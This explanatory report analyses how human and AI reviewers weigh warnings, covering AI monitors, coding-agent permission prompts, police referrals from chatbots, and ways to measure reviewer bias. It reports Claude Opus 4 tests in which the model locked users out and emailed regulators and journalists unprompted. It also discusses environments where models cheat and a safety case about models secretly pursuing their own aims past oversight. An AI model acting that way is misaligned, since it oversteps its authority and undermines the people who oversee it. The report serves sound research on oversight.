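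The labels in the last column told the reviewing model which restaurant each extract described. Without them, the model had some reason to reject a correct recommendation, since it could not match the praise or complaints to a restaurant. It gave this reason in about 60 percent of its wrong rejections, and never gave it when the labels were present. But the assistant's account did not change what the model could confirm, so missing labels cannot justify the rise from 58 to 96 percent.

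Labelling the evidence also did not stop rejections from increasing as the accounts became more detailed. Qwen3-Next's rejection rate still rose from 25 to 65 percent. About half of the wrong rejections in this condition cited a requirement that no review had confirmed. Chen and colleagues suggest that a detailed account contains more claims to confirm, and that some models treat "not proven" as "wrong". This second tendency resembles a precautionary default.

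Across all five models, without labels, the decision criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58 and accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, while sensitivity (d') stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. A person could not have used Qwen3-Next's stated confidence to find its wrong rejections, because that confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

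Chen and colleagues calculate that adding a detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. However, half of the recommendations in their experiment were wrong. If only one in 100 were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be almost 1,500 times as bad.

### AI reviewers that accept a false all-clear

In a second experiment, AI reviewers were most easily misled by reassurance. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in C and C++ code. They also gave the models notes from a *static analyser*, a program that examines code without running it. Each piece of code came in a vulnerable version and a repaired one, which usually differed by an added safety check.

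Some of the notes given to the model were deliberately false. They were either false assurances that the vulnerable code contained a check it lacked, or false alarms that the repaired code lacked a check it contained. Liu and Gao compared each with true notes about the same operations, so that only the truth of the notes differed. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four companies.

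False assurances led some models to miss more vulnerable functions. Deepseek-chat found 75 percent of them when the notes were true and 64 percent when the notes were falsely reassuring. Liu and Gao added seven models to test their first results, and detection fell significantly in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

No model became significantly less accurate because of false alarms, and some improved. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67 percent of the repaired functions when given true notes and 79 percent when given false alarms. It disputed the note in 80 percent of its answers to false alarms, compared with 28 percent of its answers to false assurances.

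Liu and Gao's explanation is that an alarm gives the model something to look for. A model told that a check is missing at line 11 goes there and finds it, while a model told that the check is present has a reason to move on. To test whether the models could have caught the false assurances, they asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate step. It refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms, which suggests that its mistakes during the audits came mostly from not looking.

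Besides attention, the difference reflects how hard each kind of claim is to disprove. A model can disprove a false alarm by finding one line of code, but to disprove a false assurance it has to show that something is missing. In Liu and Gao's count, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm for 48 of 57 functions and every false assurance for 36.

Checking claims separately also improved the audits. On 300 new pairs, Liu and Gao first had deepseek-chat check each claim, then showed it which ones the code contradicted. The share of vulnerable functions it found despite false assurances rose from 54 to 66 percent, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. Another model, qwen-plus, gained only 6 points, which was not significant.

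Telling a model during the audit to be careful was less reliable. Presenting assurances as claims still to be verified raised detection from 64 to 82 percent in an early test. When Liu and Gao tried this on new code, detection rose only from 38 to 45 percent, an increase that could have been chance.

Verification can also remove true warnings. When deepseek-chat checked the analyser's true notes, it wrongly refuted 45 percent of the concerns but only 2 percent of the assurances. These errors did not reduce its accuracy in the final test, perhaps because it still received the refuted claims and could assess the code independently. A monitoring system that deleted every refuted flag would prevent the next reviewer from seeing those warnings.

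### Why the two experiments point in different directions

Both experiments included false assurances. The fullest account in Chen and colleagues' experiment included the false claim that the assistant had confirmed the condition it had broken, but the models caught the error every time. Similar claims about code led many of the models in Liu and Gao's experiment to miss real flaws.

One likely reason is that some claims were harder to check than others. A model reviewing a restaurant recommendation could expose the error with one of a few short extracts, while a model auditing code might have to read 150 lines to confirm that a check was missing. The claims also came from different sources. Chen and colleagues warned their models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told them to verify its claims. That assistant was vouching for its own work, whereas the notes in the other experiment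 came from a separate tool with no apparent stake in the verdict.

The two findings are therefore compatible. A model may readily catch a false claim when it has reason to doubt the claim and can easily test it. If the test is inconclusive, the model may reject the work, and if the claim seems to come from a neutral tool, the model may not test it at all. This is only a possible explanation, because no model took part in both experiments and neither experiment varied a claim's source separately from how hard the claim was to check.

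The first person to review a monitor's flag may also receive the agent's explanation of what it did. Together, the experiments suggest that this explanation could cause needless rejections or missed problems, depending on how easy it is to check. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its auto mode classifier sees a transcript, so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. Chen and colleagues recommend something similar for models that prove too suspicious.

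Neither experiment tested people, and the results may not apply to them. The medical students described earlier could check a reference work, yet they usually acted on false alerts that named a drug they could have looked up. Naming a danger may be enough to prompt a model to check, but a busy person who expects the software to be right may comply without checking.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

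People who use coding agents often dismiss the warning instead. Before auto mode, Claude Code normally needed the user's permission to run a command or change a file. This permission prompt resembles a warning because it stops the work for a person to check, but it appears before routine commands as well as dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts (an earlier figure was 93 percent). As with overridden drug alerts, a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they do not approve everything. However, they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they see danger in it.

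Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) blocked the command, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like alert fatigue, but Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands they blocked. If that share stayed at 3 percent, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, the testers' ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones (d') fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, so they could barely do it by the end. If the share fell from 3 to 0.5 percent, that ability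 did not change, and they only began to require more evidence before blocking a command.

Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have made little difference in this test. The testers blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of all dangerous commands, compared with 89 percent for the classifier alone. A person who saw only the few commands that the classifier flagged as doubtful might read them more closely, but the experiment did not test this.

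The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so the owners of real systems may be more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the findings too, because it used them to support making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

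According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had already turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some hospital staff similarly switch off noisy alarms.

### How laboratory staff treat flags

No published experiment appears to measure how staff at AI laboratories treat flags about AI agents, so it is unknown whether they tend to accept doubtful flags, like the inexperienced radiologists in the aneurysm study, or approve almost everything, like Claude Code's users. GovAI recommends that companies send synthetic attacks through the whole chain and report how many the human reviewers escalate and how long detection takes. Adding harmless transcripts to the exercise would also measure the reviewers' false-alarm rate.

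OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. GovAI notes that this reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The result also doesn't show how employees respond to the monitor's flags.

The closest published evidence comes from Anthropic's checks on its *training environments*, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. Automated monitors flag environments where a model could cheat or that are impossible to complete, and people decide whether each flag is right. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use too long.

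This was a serious mistake, because Anthropic believes that training in such environments contributes disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems, and put those back only after repairing them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise. Tighter criteria alone would reduce misses but create more work on environments that have nothing wrong with them.

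Anthropic did not say how many flags the reviewers dismissed wrongly or rightly, so the reviewers' sensitivity and criterion are unknown. The flags were also about training tasks rather than an agent's conduct, and a reviewer might be more reluctant to dismiss a warning that an agent had attacked something. Even so, laboratory staff in this case dismissed flags rather than accepting whatever looked like a warning.

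Developers sometimes rely on human oversight without evidence of this kind. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it understood its situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet both conditions. The stealth condition depends on oversight, because a less stealthy model is harmless only if someone would catch it.

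Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object that DeepMind assumed people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The safety case cited "threat modelling and examples" as support for this claim, but the reviewers found no formal modelling or worked examples in it, only a short comparison with human employees, whom oversight has supposedly kept from doing serious damage.

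The reviewers offer two counterexamples in which nobody was hiding anything. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Ordinary controls failed both times, so a model with similar access might not need to be exceptionally stealthy to do great harm.

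Barrett and colleagues also argue that AI agents are harder to oversee than employees. Agents work faster, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and they may produce more than people can review. Reviewers are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by what the models write. DeepMind had listed related weaknesses in its argument, but the safety case did not specify who would review what, or how.

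It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on a release or published it only as research. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with the company and no measurements of its reviewers' performance. They object that the safety case gives no evidence that the oversight works, though it may work well.

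## What happens when an AI system reports a person to the authorities?

A flag about a user can lead to a police investigation, while a flag about an AI agent usually stays inside the company that runs the agent.

### From a chat to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles suspected violence. Automated systems scan what people write, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. The staff can dismiss a flag, ban the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

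An agency that receives a report may pass it on to another agency. OpenAI reported a user in Brazil to the FBI, which forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

At most of these steps, passing a tip on is easier than stopping it. An official who forwards a tip leaves the decision to someone else and doesn't have to find out whether the tip is true, while one who stops it may have to explain why if someone dies.

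People further along the chain can also mistake each referral for new evidence. Suppose a company reviewer, an FBI analyst and a ministry official all read the same messages and pass them on. A local police officer may think three organisations each found the threat credible, but an organisation that forwards everything adds no information. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

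Police can receive less evidence than the company's reviewers had. In the Brazilian case, the user's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the user's messages and not ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo. The replies might show that a violent message was part of a story, so without them police may be less able than the reviewers to tell a real threat from a harmless conversation. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that experts have stressed the need to examine such conversations in full.

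### An example with a billion users

Even very accurate screening produces many false referrals when few users are dangerous. Suppose 1,000 of a company's billion users are planning violence. A classifier catches 90 percent of them and falsely flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. This produces 900 true flags and about a million false ones. Reviewers pass on 90 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones. The police receive 810 true referrals and about 10,000 false ones, so about 7.5 percent of the referrals are true.

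These reviewers are highly skilled, with a d' of 3.6, compared with 2.0 for the radiologists in the Swedish screening programme. If the normal-curve assumption holds, reviewers with the same skill could be much stricter, forwarding only one in 10,000 false flags, and still forward 46 percent of the true ones.

| | Cautious reviewers | Strict reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| People planning violence whom the company refers | 810 | 410 |
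| People planning violence whom it does not refer | 190 | 590 |
| Other people whom it refers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of referrals that are true | 7.5% | 80% |

The cautious reviewers refer 400 more people who are planning violence and 9,900 more who are not, which is about 25 additional false referrals for each additional true one. Their policy is better only if failing to refer someone who is planning violence is more than about 25 times as bad as referring someone who isn't.

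That test can be hard to pass even when lives are at stake, because some people would abandon their plans anyway and the police cannot stop everyone else. If only one true referral in ten prevents an attack, the attack has to be about 250 times as bad as a needless referral.

The example also assumes that reviewers perform better than they probably would in practice. At five minutes per flag, a million flags would keep about 46 people busy for a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Only about one in 1,100 flags in the example is true, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are this rare.

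OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, far fewer than the 10,810 in the example. Its reviewers may be stricter, or its classifiers may flag fewer people. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but Rijo notes that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not listed the figures it will contain.

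### Tumbler Ridge and the case for reporting more

Canadian police say an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the suspect's ChatGPT account about eight months before the attack without telling the police.

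O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers had considered a ban and a referral. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police about the user's descriptions of gun violence, and management decided against it. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

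The flag reached people who took it seriously enough to discuss calling the police, but the company still stopped it. This is strong evidence that reviewers don't accept everything that looks like a warning.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would refer the same account today. The evidence in the account has not changed, so in signal detection terms OpenAI has shifted its criterion toward reporting. According to the letter, the new criteria came from work with outside experts that began "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently started to reconsider its policy before the shooting.

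A lower threshold would not have solved every problem in this case, because the shooter had also used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. A company that bans someone without telling the police may lose track of that person if they return under another account. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who come back and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

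The Tumbler Ridge case is a good argument for reporting more, but it is not enough to determine where the threshold should be. The public knows about this account because its owner went on to kill people, but does not know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned without any violence following. If one in 1,000 of these banned accounts belonged to a future mass shooter, many people would accept 999 needless police inquiries to prevent one shooting, provided that the police could have prevented it. Far fewer would accept 99,999 needless inquiries if the rate were one in 100,000.

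The case has also made it riskier for a company to stop a flag from reaching the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Later in September 2026, British Columbia sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Whatever the courts decide, other AI companies now have a good reason to refer more of their doubtful cases to the police.

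### Child-protection tips and the case for reporting less

American law penalizes online platforms more for failing to report child sexual abuse material than for reporting too much. Platforms must report apparent abuse material that they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Since 2024, a court can fine a platform with at least 100 million monthly users up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report. Excessive reporting carries no comparable fine, and the law largely protects platforms from lawsuits over their reports. These incentives resemble those in Takáts's model of banks, where heavy fines for missed reports can lead a bank to report everything.

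In 2026, American investigators complained that AI-generated tips from Meta were often unusable. Automated tips can also raise a legal problem. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that the police should have obtained a warrant before opening images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have been more permissive. Where *Wilson* applies, a platform that skips human review saves its staff some time, but the police may need a warrant to find out whether the tip is true.

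A tip can be correct about an image and still be unusable because it lacks the information investigators need to find the person who shared it. Complaints about unusable tips are therefore better evidence that platforms should send fuller reports than that they should ignore more of their flags.

Tips about images can also be much more accurate than the referrals in the billion-user example. At fal, the firm that tried OpenAI's new image classifier, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags. Reviewers can usually tell whether an image shows abuse, but they cannot tell whether someone who writes about violence will commit it.

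### The person who is reported

A case in Florida suggests a referral can uncover a real danger. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *USA Today*, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. ChatGPT's replies were missing in this case too, but an officer judged that the messages showed repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

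The police then found evidence outside the chat. The woman had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him, and said she had been too afraid to break up with him in person. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written death threats, and received eight years of probation.

Even in this case, an important detail in the chat may have been wrong. The man told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

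The Brazilian case is harder to judge. The authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) attributes his release to a delay in the investigation, so the release does not mean that the referral was a false alarm.

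If he is innocent, he lost almost two months of freedom because of what he wrote to a chatbot. In the billion-user example, the cautious reviewers wrongly referred 10,000 people. If 1% of them, or 100 people, each spent 54 days in custody, they would lose nearly 15 years of freedom in total.

A company that considers only its own losses leaves out the harm to the person reported. Suppose it considers a missed referral 100 times as bad as a needless one. It will prefer the cautious reviewers in the example, because 100 is well above the break-even ratio of 25. Now suppose a needless referral also does nine times as much harm to the person reported as to the company. The total harm from a needless referral is then ten times what the company assumed, so the ratio falls to 10, which is below break-even, and the strict reviewers become the better choice.

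The company may also leave out much of the harm to victims of violence, which would push the ratio back up. But victims and governments can sue over a missed referral after an attack, while someone wrongly reported may never learn where the accusation came from. The company's own losses therefore probably reflect the harm from missed referrals better than the harm from false alarms.

The harm from a false referral also depends on what the police do with it. One person might get a short visit, and another might spend weeks in jail. OpenAI has not disclosed which countries received its referrals, and it can't control what happens after the FBI passes one on.

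Less drastic responses, such as routing a request to a weaker model, can be justified on weaker evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations. A user can appeal a ban but can't get back time spent in custody. However, ending the chat may not be enough to stop someone who really is planning an attack.

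### Models that report people on their own

In all these cases, a company decided whether to contact the authorities. An AI agent with access to email can contact them itself. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model sometimes did this in tests where its users were engaged in serious wrongdoing, it had access to a computer's command line, and it was given an instruction such as "take initiative". It locked users out of systems and emailed journalists and law enforcement about the wrongdoing.

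In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented pharmaceutical company and found documents about a plan to falsify drug trial results. Its instructions were to "act boldly" in service of its values and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. A simulated user asked it a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed the Food and Drug Administration and another federal office, copying the financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica.

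The email would have been hard for a regulator to ignore. It described three concealed patient deaths, warned that the company would soon destroy the data and offered "all documentation and testimony". Its figures were also consistent, since the 87 serious adverse events the company planned to report and the 55 it planned to hide add up to the stated total of 142. But all the numbers were invented for the test, and a model that accurately repeats a forged document will produce an equally consistent report.

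Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations per model for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 cases (14 percent) for Opus 4 and 36 to 45 for each of three other Claude models. Opus 4's actions were also often more extreme. The counts include actions other than reporting people, and the tests created tempting or compromising situations, so these figures do not estimate how often the models would report someone in ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced all four.

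Anthropic said this kind of whistleblowing was perhaps appropriate in principle, but warned that it could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. For example, an agent might find a draft plan that the company's lawyers had already rejected, or a file from a fraud-training exercise. An employee could ask a colleague about it, but an agent that emails a regulator immediately doesn't find out that there is an innocent explanation. Copying in a journalist makes the mistake worse, because a correction may not undo the damage to the accused person's reputation.

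Someone could also provoke a false report on purpose. A competitor or resentful employee could plant forged records in an agent's files so that the agent makes the accusation and they stay anonymous. The regulator would then have to choose between investigating a company that may be innocent and ignoring a possible danger to patients.

Regulators also have less reason to believe an AI agent than to believe a human whistleblower. An employee who reports an employer risks their job, which discourages frivolous accusations and makes a serious one more credible. An agent takes no such risk, and thousands of copies can make the same mistake. If agents handled ten million tasks a day and wrongly reported someone in one task out of 100,000, the authorities would receive 100 false reports daily. Reviewers would then have less time for reports from employees.

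## How can a review team measure its bias towards warnings and reduce it?

A team can measure how readily it accepts warnings by hiding cases with known answers among its real ones. Real cases alone are seldom enough, because the team never learns the truth about many of them.

### Planting cases with known answers

Many airports already use a partial version of this test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags, partly to identify screeners who miss too many. A screener who flagged every bag would get a perfect score on these images alone, so a team that wants to measure its caution has to plant harmless cases too.

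The full procedure has six steps:

1. Collect pairs of similar items, one with a real problem and one without. Experts who will not take the test should settle the right answer for each.
2. Attach a warning to both items in some pairs, which gives one true and one false warning. Attach an all-clear to both items in other pairs, which gives one false and one true reassurance.
3. Mix the items into the normal queue without telling reviewers which they are, and stop any resulting action before it affects a real person.
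4. Record which warnings the reviewers accept, and which problems they catch despite an all-clear.
5. Calculate d' and c, separately for the items with warnings and those with all-clears.
6. Repeat the test for each source, and at quiet and busy times.

If H is the share of true warnings that reviewers accept and F is the share of false ones, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 95 percent becomes 1.64. It has no finite value for 0 or 100 percent, so a team that accepts all 100 true warnings can use the standard correction that Chen and colleagues applied to their AI reviewers. The correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101.

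The planted all-clears help distinguish a precautionary default from automation bias. False all-clears may also do more damage than false warnings. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study in which radiologists handled false flags well, and warns that the risk of missing a cancer may be highest when the AI leaves a scan unmarked.

If reviewers record a decision before and after they see the AI's output, the team can use a more direct score from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). This score measures how often wrong advice turns a correct first decision into an incorrect one.

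### Keeping the test hidden and realistic

*Blind testing in firearms* says open tests can overstate accuracy, and gives as one reason that people may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, therefore sends its analysts invented cases. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the center submitted 973 of these cases between 2015 and 2018 and aimed for them to make up about 5 percent of each section's workload by 2018.

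The analysts spotted only 51 of the 901 test cases they completed. They recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for each correct discovery, charged them $1 for each wrong guess and used their reasons for suspicion to make later cases more convincing. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

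The answer key can also be wrong. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it.

Planted false warnings also have to be believable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly changed 30 percent of an AI's mammogram recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. The six radiologists often followed the wrong advice.

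The mix of planted cases can change how cautious people are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. Participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in 20 percent of the images that needed labels. A third of the images they saw had known answers, and participants received immediate feedback on these.

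When 20 percent of the feedback images showed cancer, participants missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the images they had to label. When that share was 50 percent, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the images they had to label were the same. A team that wants to measure its usual caution should therefore withhold feedback until the test is over and keep planted cases to a small part of the queue. If 8.3 percent of real warnings are true, and planted cases make up 5 percent of the queue and half of them are true, the overall share of true warnings rises only to about 10.4 percent.

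### Two teams with the same skill and different caution

Suppose two teams each review 100 true and 100 false planted warnings.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings accepted | 95 | 80 |
| False warnings accepted | 60 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 67.5% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.95 | −0.16 |

The teams have almost the same d', so on these figures they are equally good at telling true warnings from false ones. Team B looks more able if the manager considers only the share of correct decisions, because Team A accepts warnings on less evidence.

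Which team does better depends on how many warnings are true and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The next table shows the total harm from errors per 1,000 warnings, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Share of warnings that are true | Cost of a miss | Team A's total | Team B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 590 | **470** |
| 10% | 50 | **790** | 1,270 |
| 2% | 10 | 598 | **334** |
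| 2% | 50 | 638 | **494** |

Team A catches 15 more of every 100 true warnings than Team B, but it also accepts 30 more of every 100 false ones. Its extra caution is therefore worthwhile only if the cost ratio is more than twice the odds against a warning being true. If 10 percent of warnings are true, those odds are 9 to 1, so a miss has to be more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. If 2 percent are true, it has to be more than 98 times as bad. In the third row, both teams are too cautious, since dismissing every warning would have cost only 200.

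The test can establish that Team A is more cautious, but not that the teams are equally skilled. The difference in c is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.1. The difference in d' is 0.03, but its interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.6. These intervals assume that the 200 decisions are independent, and they would be wider if a few unusually difficult cases or unusual reviewers had affected many of the results.

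Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases, but a team can get by with fewer if it adds the kind that reduces the uncertainty most. Team A's d' has a standard error of about 0.25, mostly because the team accepted nearly all the true warnings, and rates close to 100 percent are hard to estimate precisely on this scale. Raising the number of true warnings to 400 would cut the error to about 0.17 without adding any false ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the opposite example, in which reviewers rarely raise false alarms and adding harmless cases helps most.

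Small teams may need years to collect enough data. Suppose a team reviews 50 transcripts a week, roughly the number Anthropic's monitors send its researchers. If planted cases made up 5 percent of the queue, a test with 200 of them would take 80 weeks. Separate results for two sources at two levels of workload would take four times as long, or more than six years. Such a team would have to hold special test sessions and accept that its reviewers know they are being tested.

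### When d' is the wrong measure

Comparing the two teams also assumes that the evidence varies equally in true and false warnings. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption fails for luggage. They had 31 professional screeners inspect simulated X-rays, once deciding as usual and once flagging bags more readily, in either order. If the assumption held, a change in caution alone would leave d' the same, but d' was lower when the screeners flagged more bags.

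One possible reason is that some prohibited items are obvious and others very hard to see, so the evidence varies more in bags that contain one. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure alongside d', with s set to 0.5:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

Here, s is the spread of the evidence in harmless cases divided by its spread in cases with a real problem. On this measure, Team A scores 1.92 and Team B scores 1.40. Team A may therefore be more skilled as well as more cautious, although a gap of this size could be due to chance. The cost table doesn't change, because it comes directly from the teams' errors.

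A value of 0.5 may not suit written warnings, but a team can estimate its own value by asking reviewers how certain they are. In the face recognition experiment, Edakoth and colleagues had volunteers rate each pair of photographs from −3 to 3 instead of just answering yes or no, then calculated d' and c at each level of certainty.

### Auditing the warnings that a team accepts

Planted cases test the reviewers, but they don't show how many real warnings were false. A team often discovers a miss when a patient falls ill or an attacker exploits a flaw, but it usually doesn't learn that a precaution, such as closing a user's account, was needless. If it investigates only its known failures, it will keep finding reasons to be more cautious and very few to be less cautious.

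Unaudited warnings can also make a problem seem more common than it is. A team that counted every flag in the 10,000-item example as a real problem would put the base rate at 5.4 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a correction for this error, which uses a sample of items with known answers:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

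With a false-positive rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 90 percent, the formula recovers the true figure of 0.5 percent. When problems are this rare, the formula is accurate only if the estimates of those rates are very good. If the team estimated the false-positive rate at 5.2 percent instead of 5, the result would fall by almost half.

A team can run a simpler audit by fully investigating a random sample of accepted warnings each month. If 8 out of 100 prove true, then probably between 4 and 15 percent of all accepted warnings are true. That rate justifies accepting them when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but perhaps not when it is 10 times as bad. The team should sample dismissed warnings too, because auditing only accepted ones will push it towards dismissing more.

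The auditor should not see the original decision. Houston's firearms section sometimes hides the first examiner's conclusions from the second, who would normally see them. In 8 of 40 such cases, the two examiners disagreed at first, although they settled every disagreement by discussion.

### Signs that a source may be exploiting reviewers

A source that benefits from a team's caution may leave traces in the team's records, but each trace can also have an innocent explanation.

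| Possible sign | Innocent explanation | A way to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept alarming wording more often than calm wording when the evidence is the same | Honest sources have mostly used urgent language for urgent problems | See whether this source's alarming warnings prove true more often than its calm ones |
| Hardly anyone checks a source's warnings afterwards | Checks are expensive, or the source has a long and good record | Audit a random sample from every source |
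| Fewer warnings prove true, but reviewers accept as many as before | The team has fixed the common problems, or the warnings are still worth accepting | Compare the share that are true with the threshold for acting |
| Warnings surge when checking tools are unavailable | The fault that disabled the tools also caused real problems | Compare the share that prove true during and outside outages |

To test for the first sign, a team can write each planted warning in a calm and an alarming version and randomly choose which one each reviewer sees. If reviewers accept one version more often, that would show that the wording affects them, but not that anyone is exploiting this.

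The third sign is easy to misread. As in the flooding example, accepting every warning can remain the best policy even when fewer of them prove true. A source can also get worse, for instance because the work has changed since its developers tested it. Gan and Gan suggest scoring an automated checker on its own against new cases with known answers. If its d' falls, it has become less able to recognise problems. If the share of true warnings falls but d' does not, this suggests that problems have become rarer or that the source now warns more readily. A source that warns more readily may be exploiting the team, or its developer may have lowered the threshold for good reason.

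### Making disagreement as easy as agreement

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop* that requiring reviewers to justify or correct anything they disagree with can discourage disagreement, even if the aim is to make them think. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. All participants could mark a figure as incorrect, but some also had to type in the right one.

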